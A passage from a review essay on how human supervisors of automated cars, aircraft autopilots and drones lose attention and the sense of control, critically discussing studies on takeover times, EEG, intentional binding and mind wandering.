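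The 15 to 25 seconds may be an overestimate. The researchers calculated several of their steering, lane-position and gaze measures over running windows of 15 or 17 seconds. If those windows included the moment of takeover, the measures would look unsettled for about that long even if the driver had recovered sooner. Steering round a slow vehicle also disturbs the car, whether or not the driver has just taken over. However, an earlier study that Schwarz and colleagues used as a model found similar times, with drivers needing around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

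These participants were also not supervisors in the sense used for Tempe or BlueCruise, because their car allowed them to ignore the road until it issued a takeover request, which it always did. The Ford drivers received no such request and had to notice for themselves that the car was not going to stop. Takeover experiments time the driver's response from the request, so their measure could not be applied to the Ford drivers.

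### Drivers who look and still crash

Much of the evidence so far concerns people who were looking elsewhere, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested drivers who were watching the road. In three experiments on a test track, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object.

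The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and the drivers' responsibility, but this did not prevent the crashes. They concluded that the drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. This is a failure of projection, the third level of situation awareness. Merat and colleagues count understanding as part of monitoring, so by their definition these drivers were out of the loop even though they were watching the road.

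Some volunteers may have expected the car to stop because they knew that researchers on a test track would not let them come to serious harm. On a real road, the sight of a stationary car ahead might frighten them into braking. The 28 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often this happens in traffic, but it is much better evidence that it can happen to sober people who have been told to supervise and have no phone to distract them.

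Expectation also affects what people notice. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched short driving videos. In the first, half of the clips contained a hazard, and viewers could detect most hazards after less than half a second of video. In the second, only 1 clip in 100 contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57 per cent of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. A driver on an empty motorway late in the evening is in a similar position to the viewers in the second study, and has very little chance of overcoming the expectation that the road is clear in a glance of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds.

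### What EEG shows about drivers

Brain recordings might reveal inattention that is not visible in a driver's gaze. In *Susceptibility to Audio Signals during Autonomous Driving*, Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018) used the P3 to gauge how much attention people in a driving simulator gave to occasional unexpected sounds while the car was parked, while it drove itself and while they drove it. The P3 over the front of the head was smaller during automated driving than in the parked car. Drivers may therefore pay less attention to a chime meant to summon them while the car drives itself than a test in a parked car would suggest.

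But the P3 was smaller still when people drove by hand and were most firmly in the loop, so a reduced P3 cannot serve as a sign of being out of the loop. The simplest reading is that driving uses up attention and that watching a car drive uses up some too. The experiment does not show whether the remaining attention in the automated car went to the road or to private thoughts. It also used sounds that did not matter to the driver's safety, whereas a real takeover alarm does matter and is louder.

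Experiments of this kind need to play sounds repeatedly, which would irritate drivers in a real car. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) instead measured the brain's ongoing rhythms, which requires no sounds. Twenty-eight people, with an average age of 27, drove a simulator by hand for an hour and supervised it as a partly automated car for another hour. They wore two EEG systems at once, a standard cap with 24 electrodes and a soft adhesive strip of ten around the ear. An eye tracker recorded how much of the time their eyes were closed, a common measure of drowsiness.

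Alpha, theta and beta activity were all higher during partly automated driving than during manual driving. All three rose over the hour in both conditions, as did eye closure. During manual driving, the cars also weaved more over time. The researchers interpret the pattern as greater fatigue and a stronger vigilance decrement in the automated car. Muscle activity from steering is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would tend to add fast activity, such as beta, to the manual drive, and beta was higher in the automated one.

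Eye closure is a bigger problem for the interpretation, because some of the extra alpha may come from drooping eyelids, which a camera could detect without electrodes. The extra theta could reflect mental effort as well as fatigue. The same signals also rose in people who were driving by hand, so they seem to reflect general tiredness, which automation makes worse, rather than a state specific to supervising.

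The two EEG systems found the same effects, which is encouraging for recording drivers outside a laboratory. This agreement does not replicate the experiment, because both systems recorded the same people at the same time. Scanlon and colleagues also report that the EEG changes became statistically significant earlier than the changes in behaviour, and suggest that EEG could detect falling vigilance sooner. It may, but an effect can also reach significance sooner because the measurement is less noisy. The finding is also an average over 28 people and does not predict the result for any one driver. Lane-keeping cannot measure a supervisor's performance while the car is steering itself, so the lane-keeping comparison comes only from manual driving.

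Neither EEG study used real traffic, where vibration and head movements would contaminate the recordings and fear of a crash might keep people more alert. Scanlon and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that an hour of supervising makes people drowsier than an hour of driving. Showing that this drowsiness leads people to miss obstacles would still require an experiment that records both.

### Could a camera catch inattention?

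Some of the weaknesses in Ford's monitoring have known remedies. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, gives top marks only to cars that warn drivers both after a single three-second look away and after a total of ten seconds looking away within any 30. Only a full two seconds of looking at the road resets the ten-second count. The cameras must also detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, and the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, has urged the federal regulator to set one.

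It is unclear whether the European rule would have saved the driver in San Antonio. The detailed record of his gaze covers only the last five seconds before the crash, and nobody knows what he did in the three seconds between the second warning and its start. If he watched the road for two of those three seconds, the count would have restarted and reached only four seconds by the crash.

Stricter rules of this kind address drivers who look away. A camera can also detect drowsiness from a driver's eyelids, but the cameras in these Fords were not designed to do so. Ford has a separate feature that estimates alertness from small variations in steering, so it does not work during hands-free driving, when drowsiness is a greater risk.

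A driver who looks at the road without attending to it is much harder to detect. Mind wandering may affect blinks and fixations, but the eye-movement classifier that Ficarella and colleagues trained did little better than chance. The drivers who crashed in Victor's study may not have been inattentive at all. They were looking at the obstacle, so even a perfect gaze tracker would have rated them attentive until they hit it. They were wrong about what the car would do next, so the researchers proposed changing the car instead of monitoring the driver more closely. They recommended that the automation either not depend on the driver to avoid a crash or share the driving in a way that leaves no doubt that the driver is in charge.

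## An autopilot experiment on the feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of being in control the sense of agency, and a person can move without having it. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed brains of conscious patients, they made movements that looked deliberate. The patients knew that their own arm had moved, but felt that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them. Similarly, a pilot may see the autopilot turn the aircraft correctly without feeling that they turned it.

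Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, explain how losing the sense of agency might put a supervisor out of the loop. When people feel in control of events, they monitor them more closely, remember them better and put more effort into them. Someone who no longer feels that the machine's actions are their own might check less, or let their mind wander. The evidence for each step comes from separate experiments, so the whole chain remains a hypothesis. In 2025, a call for doctoral candidates from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory that does much of this research, still presented agency as a proposed explanation.

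### Measuring agency through time

People's own ratings of how much control they felt are easily biased. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, point out that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control. Researchers can avoid asking directly by measuring intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it is. They take more shortening as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

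Patrick Haggard and his colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2002. Volunteers watched a fast clock hand and reported its position when they pressed a key or heard a tone. The researchers first measured how people timed a key press alone and a tone alone. They then made each press produce a tone 250 milliseconds later. According to the review by Berberian and colleagues, people now placed the press 15 milliseconds later than before and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap they perceived was

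250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds

In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the brain caused a similar movement, and the tone followed at the same interval. People now perceived the movement and the tone as 308 milliseconds apart, which was longer than the actual gap. Many later experiments omit the clock and ask people to estimate the gap. This is simpler, but it cannot show whether the perceived time of the act or of the effect shifted.

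### Four settings of an autopilot

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used the method in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from ONERA with no particular expertise in flying supervised an aircraft on a set route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the display circled it in red. Avoiding it took three steps, and each of the four levels of automation divided these steps differently between the participant and the system.

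| Setting | Choosing a new heading | Entering it with a scroll wheel | Pressing the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot, with no button press |

A green light and a short sound marked the moment of engagement. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. The participant then estimated the delay between engagement and message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Each participant did nine trials at each setting, three with each delay, and then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

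With each step from manual control to full automation, the estimates grew longer and the causal ratings fell. Across the four settings, the correlation between a person's estimates and ratings averaged −0.84. Berberian and colleagues concluded that binding can measure degrees of agency in a fairly realistic task. Because the button press was the same at the first three settings, they also concluded that choosing and preparing an action contribute to the feeling of control over its result.

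The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it is calculated from four pairs of numbers per person. Any two measures that rise or fall with automation will correlate strongly. If one measure went 1, 2, 3, 4 across the settings and another went 1, 1, 1, 4, their correlation would be 0.77, even though the second did not change over the first two steps. The result is good evidence that both measures change with the level of automation, but it does not establish that, at any one setting, the people who felt most in control had the strongest binding.

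Full automation also changed what people were timing. They had no button to press, so they judged the gap between a light they had only watched and a message, which may feel longer for reasons unrelated to agency. This cannot explain the differences between the other three settings, but those differences rest on only nine estimates per person per setting. People also had more to do before pressing the button at the lower automation settings, and being busy may itself make an interval seem shorter.

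At the shortest delay, the level of automation made no reliable difference to the estimates, although several earlier studies had found stronger binding at short intervals than at long ones. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding operates within a time window that depends on the task. They compared this to rats, which best learn to avoid a food that made them ill when the illness follows after a normal digestive delay. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The experiment could also easily have missed a small effect, because each person gave only three estimates for each combination of setting and delay.

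The experiment's main limitation for studying the out-of-the-loop problem is that the simulator detected every conflict automatically, so participants did not have to notice any themselves. The researchers did not measure how well participants caught automation failures, and they left it to later research to determine whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

### Assistance that strengthens the feeling of control

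*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports that some automation can make people feel more in control. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. A computer reduced their error by a set percentage. At 90 per cent, someone whose joystick position was 100 pixels off target saw the cursor 10 pixels off. Under full automation, the cursor followed the target perfectly however they moved the joystick. The researchers did not tell participants about the assistance. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

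People felt more in control with 33 per cent assistance than with none. Their ratings at 66, 80, 85 and 90 per cent did not differ reliably from those for unassisted control, and they felt less in control at 95 per cent and under full automation. However, they rated their performance highest under full automation. The 90 per cent turning point is approximate, because the feeling of control seemed to start declining before 80 per cent and 30 people are too few to rule out a modest change.

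The two experiments automated different things. ONERA's autopilot took over whole steps, beginning with the decision, so people did less at each higher level of automation. In the experiment by Ueda and colleagues, participants moved the joystick throughout, and the computer only improved their tracking. They could credit themselves with the good tracking until the cursor's movements differed too obviously from those of their hands.

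Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which assistance made people feel more in control even after the researchers had told them about it, so being unaware of the help does not fully explain the difference. Staying continuously active doesn't always preserve the sense of agency, since Pagliari and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study in which assistance weakened it in drivers. What the machine takes over may matter more. Pagliari and colleagues also cite a study in which operators kept a strong sense of agency when a semi-automatic system corrected the path of their movements, but a much weaker one when it helped them directly towards the goal.

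Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small share of continuous control may be enough to preserve their sense of agency, and might prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. But the participants' feeling of control was partly mistaken. In recordings from one participant, the joystick strayed further from the target as assistance increased from 80 to 95 per cent, while the cursor stayed close to it. If the assistance had suddenly failed, the cursor would have jumped off target, even at levels where people felt as much in control as they did without help.

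### Does binding measure agency?

Some critics think that people perceive a shorter gap between any two events they take to be cause and effect, whether or not they feel in control. In their review, Berberian and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that a voluntary act is not enough to produce binding and that causality is the critical trigger. Wen and colleagues also think binding may reflect how causal relationships influence time perception, and they cite several studies in which binding did not match people's own ratings of agency.

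The classic reply is the magnetic-pulse condition, in which the tone followed the movement at the same interval but the perceived interval did not shorten because the movement was involuntary. However, someone whose hand moves unintentionally has little reason to think the movement caused the tone, so the comparison changes perceived causality along with intention. The autopilot experiment is a better reply because an engaged command determined the outcome at every setting, yet the interval estimates varied with how much the person had contributed. A critic could answer that the person's share in causing the outcome had also changed, but the two interpretations are then hard to separate, since feeling that one caused something is part of the sense of agency.

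*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) raises a more serious difficulty. The study analysed data from 34 people who had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. They chose the direction themselves in some trials and had to press the key a computer indicated in others. A sound followed the key press, and they estimated the delay between the two.

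When the computer did not display its confidence, people underestimated the delay by about 156 milliseconds if it chose and 121 if they did. The 2012 result implies the opposite, that binding is weaker when the computer chooses. When the computer did display its confidence, who chose made no reliable difference to binding, but binding was stronger with an unreliable computer than with a reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding with an unreliable computer, reasoning that people commit more mental effort when they can't depend on it.

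If binding tracks effort, the ONERA participants may have made less effort as the autopilot did more. That would still matter for supervision, but people can stop trying without feeling that they have lost control. Vantrepotte and colleagues did not ask participants how much control they felt, so their experiment cannot show whether binding reflected effort or the feeling of control.

### Showing what the system intends

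If lost agency helps to put supervisors out of the loop, restoring it should make them better at supervising. The usual proposal is to display what the system is about to do. This draws on Daniel Wegner's theory that people feel they caused an event when a matching thought comes just before it and no other cause is apparent. In one of his experiments, participants looked in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward, so that the other person's hands appeared where their own would be. Participants felt more control over those hands if they heard an instruction before each movement.

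Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested the proposal in two experiments on aircraft supervision. Messages about what the system would do next improved people's performance and their acceptance of the system. According to Pagliari and colleagues, the messages also increased people's sense of control. This is the most direct evidence that such displays help supervisors, but the increased sense of control may not be the reason. The messages also supplied projection, the third level of situation awareness, so people may have performed better because they knew what was coming.

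Other experiments have measured agency with similar displays. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) found that showing a system's confidence in its choice was associated with stronger agency and better performance in an obstacle-avoidance task. In a reproduction of automated driving, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of Agency in Human*, found the strongest indirect signs of agency when the car explained both its immediate and its more distant intentions. In an early ONERA experiment using a game with a semi-automatic robot, however, feedback about the automation's intentions did not affect how much control players felt. Their feeling of control depended on how much authority they had over the robot and how well they did.

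To test whether a sense of agency itself helps, researchers would have to increase it without giving people useful information. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* describes one way to do this, by having an automated object respond to the user's action in a way that is irrelevant to the task. Changing the machine's appearance may also work. *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* (Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues, 2023) found that people had a much weaker sense of agency when working with a simple motor than with a human partner, but a stronger one with a humanoid robot than with the motor.

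If supervisors caught more failures after a change of this kind, a stronger sense of agency would be a likely cause. If they only felt more in control, the change could be dangerous, because they would be more confident without understanding the system any better. Pagliari and colleagues accept that illusions of control raise ethical questions, but think these must be weighed against the benefit of keeping an operator engaged.

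### Brain activity and the feeling of control

Neither the autopilot experiment nor Ueda's experiment recorded brain activity, so most of the neural evidence comes from simpler tasks. Wen and colleagues describe studies in which the N1 and P3 waves were smaller after an effect that people felt they had caused. One explanation is that the brain predicts the results of its own commands and cancels part of its response to those results, which may also be why people cannot tickle themselves.

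On that account, supervisors who had lost the sense of agency should have a larger P3 after the machine acts, while those who had stopped paying attention should have a smaller one, like the pilots who missed alarms in Dehais's simulator. Someone in both states might have a P3 of ordinary size, so researchers cannot infer lost agency from the P3 alone.

Brain responses to separate events overlap when a person moves continuously, so researchers look at brain rhythms instead. Two studies that Wen and colleagues cite found that alpha activity over the brain's movement areas drops when people feel in control of what they are moving. It also drops when people prepare a movement or focus their attention, so a drop is an ambiguous sign of feeling in control even in someone using a joystick, and it is harder to interpret in a supervisor whose hands are still.

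Pagliari and colleagues cite an experiment that more closely resembles pressing a button to approve a machine's choice. When people acted under coercion, their brains processed the outcome more like the result of a passive movement than of an intentional action. The comparison is limited, however, because the orders came from another person and a supervisor can usually refuse a machine's suggestion.

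ONERA's BLADE project, which began in 2019, used people's ability to predict an event as a proxy for their sense of control. *Decoding and monitoring operators' cognitive states*, a summary on the website of the French research funding agency ANR, reports that people felt more in control of events they could predict. The researchers linked the ability to predict events to the N1, the P3 and the P2, a positive wave between the other two. Machine-learning programs also decoded predicted events from the EEG more accurately than unpredicted ones.

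Prediction is an imperfect substitute for agency, since a train passenger can predict every stop without feeling in control of the train. For safety, though, prediction might be more useful to detect than agency. The drivers who crashed in Victor's test-track study were wrong about what their car would do, and an EEG response to a surprising action could reveal such a mistake, but only after the machine had acted.

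## Experiments on attention drift during autopilot monitoring

Pagliari and colleagues proposed that supervisors who lose the feeling of control may let their minds wander. Other ONERA researchers have studied mind wandering itself. In two experiments they interrupted people supervising an autopilot and asked what they were thinking about, and in a third they looked for signs of drifting attention in eye movements. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about why people watching for rare events miss more of them over time, and mind wandering is one proposed explanation.

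### Why watching gets worse with time

British radar operators in the Second World War spent long periods watching for infrequent signals. In a laboratory version of this job, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand advance in regular steps and report the rare occasions when it skipped one. They detected fewer skips as the session went on. Laboratory studies have found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, many times since. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) states that most of the decline usually happens in the first 15 minutes.

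Resource theories attribute the decline in attention to exhaustion, since watching for rare signals is stressful and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. According to underload theories, the task demands too little to hold attention, which drifts without the person noticing. In mind-wandering theories, private thoughts also compete with the task. In some versions this competition resembles a decision, because people learn how seldom they need to attend to the task and turn to thoughts that seem more worthwhile.

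These theories make different predictions. If resources run out, performance should fall with time worked and recover after a rest. If underload is the problem, performance should suffer most during idle stretches and improve with extra activity. If mind wandering causes the lapses, misses should coincide with it. But the predictions overlap, because a tired person may also find it harder to keep their thoughts on the task. A rise in mind wandering over a session therefore fits all three theories.

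A 1966 experiment by Antrobus and colleagues fits poorly with the mind-wandering account. They used a sham news report to convince male students that their deferment from the Vietnam draft was no longer valid. In the vigilance task that followed, these students reported more unrelated thoughts than a control group but did not perform significantly worse. Sharpe (2025) argues more generally, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans in principle. If that is right, training and better displays could reduce lapses but not eliminate them.

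### What airline pilots think about while monitoring

Flight 401 flew into the ground while none of its crew was watching the altitude. Airlines responded by having one pilot fly and the other monitor, which includes calling out altitudes during climbs and descents. Casner and Schooler tested how well this works with 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator, the same pilots whose manual skills Casner, Geven and colleagues examined. As monitoring pilots, they missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 per cent), and only one made every callout.

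The pilots did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first. This is only weak evidence against exhaustion, because the segments lasted 16.5 minutes on average and other duties, such as radio calls, repeatedly interrupted the monitoring. Pilots made 82 per cent of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42 per cent when they were doing something else as the callout fell due.

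About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight, and 36 per cent of the time they said they were not. In the arrival phase, where altitude callouts come in quick succession, pilots made 68 per cent of their callouts when they reported unrelated thoughts at the next question, compared with 91 per cent when they reported being on task. In the approach phase, where callouts are further apart, they made a higher percentage when they reported unrelated thoughts, but that figure (12 of 13 callouts) is based on very few cases.

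Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots saved unrelated thoughts for the gaps between callouts when they could. Seli and colleagues (2018) similarly found that people adjust their mind wandering when they expect a task's demands to change. In the approach phase, 84 per cent of the pilots' reports of unrelated thoughts came in gaps, but their timing was less precise than this suggests, because about 74 per cent of all the questions also came in gaps. Across both phases, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 43 per cent of the time when asked in a gap and about 30 per cent of the time when asked while a callout was pending.

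A pilot's role made more difference. The same people reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time as the pilot flying and 41 per cent as the pilot monitoring, although both pilots are in effect watching the automation when it is flying. Other duties took up similar amounts of their time in both roles. A weaker sense of responsibility or agency in the monitoring role might explain the difference, as might a judgement that a colleague would deal with any problem. Exhaustion does not explain it well.

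An earlier experiment, *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), helps to separate the effects of automation from those of idleness. Eighteen pilots flew an arrival into New York and chose how much of the descent to automate. With more automation, they thought less about the immediate task (27 per cent of answers, against 50 with less automation) and more about the rest of the flight (56 per cent against 29). Unrelated thoughts were about equally common with more automation (18 per cent) and less (21 per cent), and depended far more on whether the pilots had something to do. They reported such thoughts 25 per cent of the time when nobody was operating the automation's controls and 2 per cent when somebody was.

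This supports the underload account, since the pilots' minds wandered from the flight when they had nothing to do. The comparison of automation levels is less reliable, because only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level and pilots probably chose that level in circumstances that also affected their thoughts.

### A drone autopilot that failed rarely or often

Complacency theory suggests that trust in a reliable machine frees attention, which could then go to private thoughts. If so, people's minds should wander more when the automation is more reliable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested this with 16 ONERA volunteers, who supervised a simulated drone in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. About every 45 seconds, the drone met a group of obstacles and its autopilot turned left or right. Participants clicked one button to acknowledge each turn and another to order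 an emergency descent if the autopilot had turned towards a second obstacle. The autopilot turned the wrong way in 5 of 67 encounters (7 per cent) in one session and in 27 (40 per cent) in the other.

About every two minutes, a second screen prompted participants to report where their attention had been. They could choose the task, something related to it (such as how well they were doing), something unrelated (such as their last meal) or an outside distraction. They also rated how much they trusted the autopilot and how much mental effort the task required.

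Unrelated thoughts made up 30 per cent of answers in the first ten minutes and 31, 33, 38 and 47 per cent in the next four blocks. The autopilot's reliability had no detectable effect on how often people's minds wandered. People clearly noticed the difference in reliability, rating their trust in the reliable version at an average of 3.8 out of 5 and in the unreliable one at 2.9, but their trust did not predict mind wandering either.

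This result counts against a simple link from trust to mind wandering, but sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest one. Even the reliable autopilot failed about once every ten minutes, so no participant experienced the months without incident in which a real supervisor learns to trust a system. The timing of the errors may also have hidden a difference, because three of the reliable autopilot's five errors came in the last ten minutes and could have drawn attention back to the task when it would otherwise have drifted most.

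In the ten seconds before each question, people's pupils averaged 3.75 millimetres when they then reported unrelated thoughts and 3.93 when they reported being focused. They also blinked more before reporting unrelated thoughts, about seven times a minute instead of five. The difference in pupil size is small compared with the spread in the measurements, about 0.6 millimetres. To reduce the effect of changing light, the researchers used only moments when people were looking at the main screen. Tiredness may still explain part of the difference, since pupils often shrink with fatigue and unrelated thoughts were most common at the end. Other studies have found wider pupils during mind wandering. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* attributes the conflicting results to pupils being narrow when attention turns inward and wide when something external distracts it.

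People also rated the task as less demanding when their minds had wandered, although its demands had not changed. A supervisor whose mind wanders may therefore underestimate how much attention the machine needs. The researchers did not design the experiment to compare performance, and it does not show that people missed more failures when their minds wandered. The detection counts for the two sessions also appear to be swapped, since the paper gives an average of 23 detected errors for the session that contained five.

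It also cannot show whether automation makes minds wander more than manual work does, because every participant used an autopilot throughout. ONERA's 2018 paper cites preliminary results in which automation increased mind wandering, but a 2021 paper by the same researchers mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference.

### Do wandering minds hear less?

According to the perceptual decoupling hypothesis, the brain processes the outside world less during mind wandering because private thoughts share some brain processes with perception. Kam and Handy (2013), in *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind*, contrast this with the executive failure hypothesis, in which minds wander because mental control fails to keep attention on the goal. If control has failed, the brain no longer suppresses irrelevant sights and sounds, so its responses to them should stay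 the same or grow.

Kam and her colleagues found that irrelevant tones evoked a smaller N1 shortly before people reported mind wandering, and irrelevant visual signals evoked a smaller P1, an early wave in the response to sights. The P3 also shrank, even when people were looking at photographs of hands in painful situations. These results favour decoupling, although Kam and Handy accept that control might fail first and decoupling might follow once private thoughts have begun.

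Most evidence on how mind wandering affects EEG comes from simple laboratory tasks. In *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021) looked for the same effects in people supervising a drone on autopilot. Eighteen people took part in a 55-minute session, and 15 were included in the analysis. The autopilot made only two errors in 70 encounters. Participants also pressed a key whenever they heard a beep, which happened every 20 to 40 seconds. About one beep in three came just before a question about their attention, and the researchers compared the EEG around those beeps between the different answers.

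A background noise that pulsed 40 times a second played throughout. The brain responds to such a sound with activity at the same rate, called a steady-state response. If this response weakened when the supervisor's mind wandered, researchers could use it to track attention continuously, without interrupting the supervisor with beeps.

| Measure | Task-related thoughts, compared with focus | Unrelated thoughts, compared with focus |
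|---|---|---|
| N1 after a beep | No reliable difference | About a third smaller (6.1 instead of 9.4 microvolts) |
| P3 after a beep | About half as large again (12.7 instead of 8.2 microvolts) | No reliable difference |
| Alpha activity at the back of the head, before a beep | No reliable difference | Slightly higher |
| Steady-state response to the pulsing noise | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
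| Time taken to respond to a beep | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The smaller N1 and higher alpha activity support decoupling during unrelated thoughts. The P3 results fit less well, because Kam and Handy's evidence suggests that the P3 should have shrunk during unrelated thoughts. It did not, and it grew during task-related ones. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people who said they were focused had concentrated on the drone and shut out the beeps, while those thinking about the task in general had more attention left for sounds. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If it is correct, a weak response to a sound can mean that a supervisor is concentrating hard on the screen.

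Each person answered 32 questions, which leaves only about 10 to 12 beeps for each state of attention, too few for a clear average in one person's recording. The researchers also measured the N1 between 180 and 200 milliseconds after the beep, whereas the N1 to a sound usually peaks at around 100 milliseconds. The P2, the positive wave that follows the N1, may therefore have affected the result.

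The steady-state response was clearly visible in the recordings but did not change with attention. The experiment had 15 participants, which may have been too few to detect a modest change. Participants were also told to ignore the noise, so they may already have been suppressing it. Gouraud and colleagues also consider the possibility that mind wandering leaves the earliest stages of hearing intact.

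Participants answered nearly all the beeps and were no slower when their thoughts had wandered. Decoupling was therefore too weak to affect an easy response to a simple sound. Researchers do not yet know whether it would delay a harder judgement, such as recognising that an autopilot has turned the wrong way.

Unrelated thoughts again made up over a third of the answers, but this time they peaked in the second of four blocks and then declined. The beeps may have kept drawing people back to the task, or participants may have made a fresh effort as the end approached. Either way, time alone does not reliably produce the rise found in 2018, as it should if monitoring gradually exhausts people.

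### Long waits and long sessions

In an eye-tracking experiment, Ficarella and colleagues separated the time since a person last had something to do from total time on the task. Over 90 minutes, twelve volunteers judged whether changes made by the autopilot were correct, with waits of 8 to 92 seconds before the changes. A change was correct if it went in the same direction, up or down, as the previous one.

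The researchers made short waits the most frequent, so that the chance of a change in the next few seconds stayed about the same however long a person had waited. If all waiting times had been equally common, someone who had already waited 80 seconds would have known that a change was due and could have prepared for it. Even with this design, people responded more slowly after long waits.

Scanning changed only slightly with these slower responses. According to the fitted models, people made about 10 per cent fewer saccades before a change that followed the longest wait than before one that followed the shortest, and their fixations were about 3 per cent longer. Blinking changed more with time on the task. Between the first and last tenths of the session, blinks became roughly 60 per cent more frequent and 20 per cent longer.

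Ficarella and colleagues suggest that participants' minds may have wandered during the long waits, but they did not ask participants what they were thinking about. The eye data give some reason to doubt this explanation. After long waits, participants blinked less, moved their eyes less and fixated for longer, whereas people in the 2018 experiment blinked more when they had unrelated thoughts and showed no reliable change in saccades or fixation length. The long waits may instead have left participants less ready to respond, without any unrelated thoughts.

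The evidence for falling vigilance is also indirect, because the researchers inferred it from eye measurements alone. People may blink more after an hour and a half at a screen simply because their eyes are tired. A vigilance decrement is a decline in performance, but responses did not slow over the session and may have become slightly faster. Accuracy also held steady, although the analysis left out the roughly one in ten changes that participants did not respond to. The break halfway through may have helped maintain performance.

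Underload explains the slower responses after long waits more easily than exhaustion does, because the waits gave people less to do. Response times also showed no sign of exhaustion building up over the 90 minutes, though it should have if waiting for a signal is the tiring part of the task, as a defender of resource theory could argue.

The classifier used to predict slow responses from the eye data was at most 56 per cent accurate. It relied mostly on saccades, fixation length and blink length.

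### Can people report where their attention was?

Two of the three ONERA experiments and both pilot studies depend on people describing their own thoughts. Head and Helton have objected that people who realise they have performed badly may blame a wandering mind. Researchers would then mistake a result of the error for its cause. ONERA's researchers tried to prevent this by timing most questions independently of the obstacles and by including a separate answer for people who were worrying about a mistake. In the 2018 experiment, they also discarded eye data from any ten-second period in which the person had clicked a button. These precautions make the objection less damaging to the pupil results, because people do not usually know how wide their pupils are.

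Pilots may have a different reason to give inaccurate answers, since admitting to daydreams could harm their reputation. Nearly all the pilots in *Thoughts in Flight* admitted to some unrelated thoughts, which suggests that they were not hiding them completely. But they probably under-reported such thoughts, particularly with an experimenter sitting behind them.

Participants who answer honestly can still choose the wrong category. One of the three people excluded from the 2021 analysis had labelled 85 per cent of their thoughts as task-related, but had not fully understood the distinction between the categories. The available answers can also leave out a mental state. In the experiment described in *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, 26 people could also report that they were thinking about nothing, and they did so about 12 per cent of the time. ONERA's participants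 did not have this option, so they would have had to report an empty mind as something else.

When participants must choose one category to describe their thoughts, their answers cannot show whether several kinds of thought occurred together. According to the review *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*, Shinagawa and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 per cent to investigate whether this happens. Differences in method may partly explain why estimates of the time people spend mind wandering range from 24 to 60 per cent in the studies that Gouraud and colleagues reviewed in 2017.

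Self-reports carry some information about performance. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* cites several studies in which people responded less consistently, but not reliably more slowly, when they reported unrelated thoughts. This may be why the 2021 experiment found no difference in average response times, since an average can stay the same while a few responses become dangerously late.

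The reports are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring how often minds wander. If pilots are reluctant to admit to daydreaming, this should affect their answers in both roles, so it is unlikely to explain why they reported twice as many unrelated thoughts when monitoring. Asking is impractical during real work because each question interrupts the supervisor and may restore the attention it is meant to measure.

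### Signs that precede a lapse

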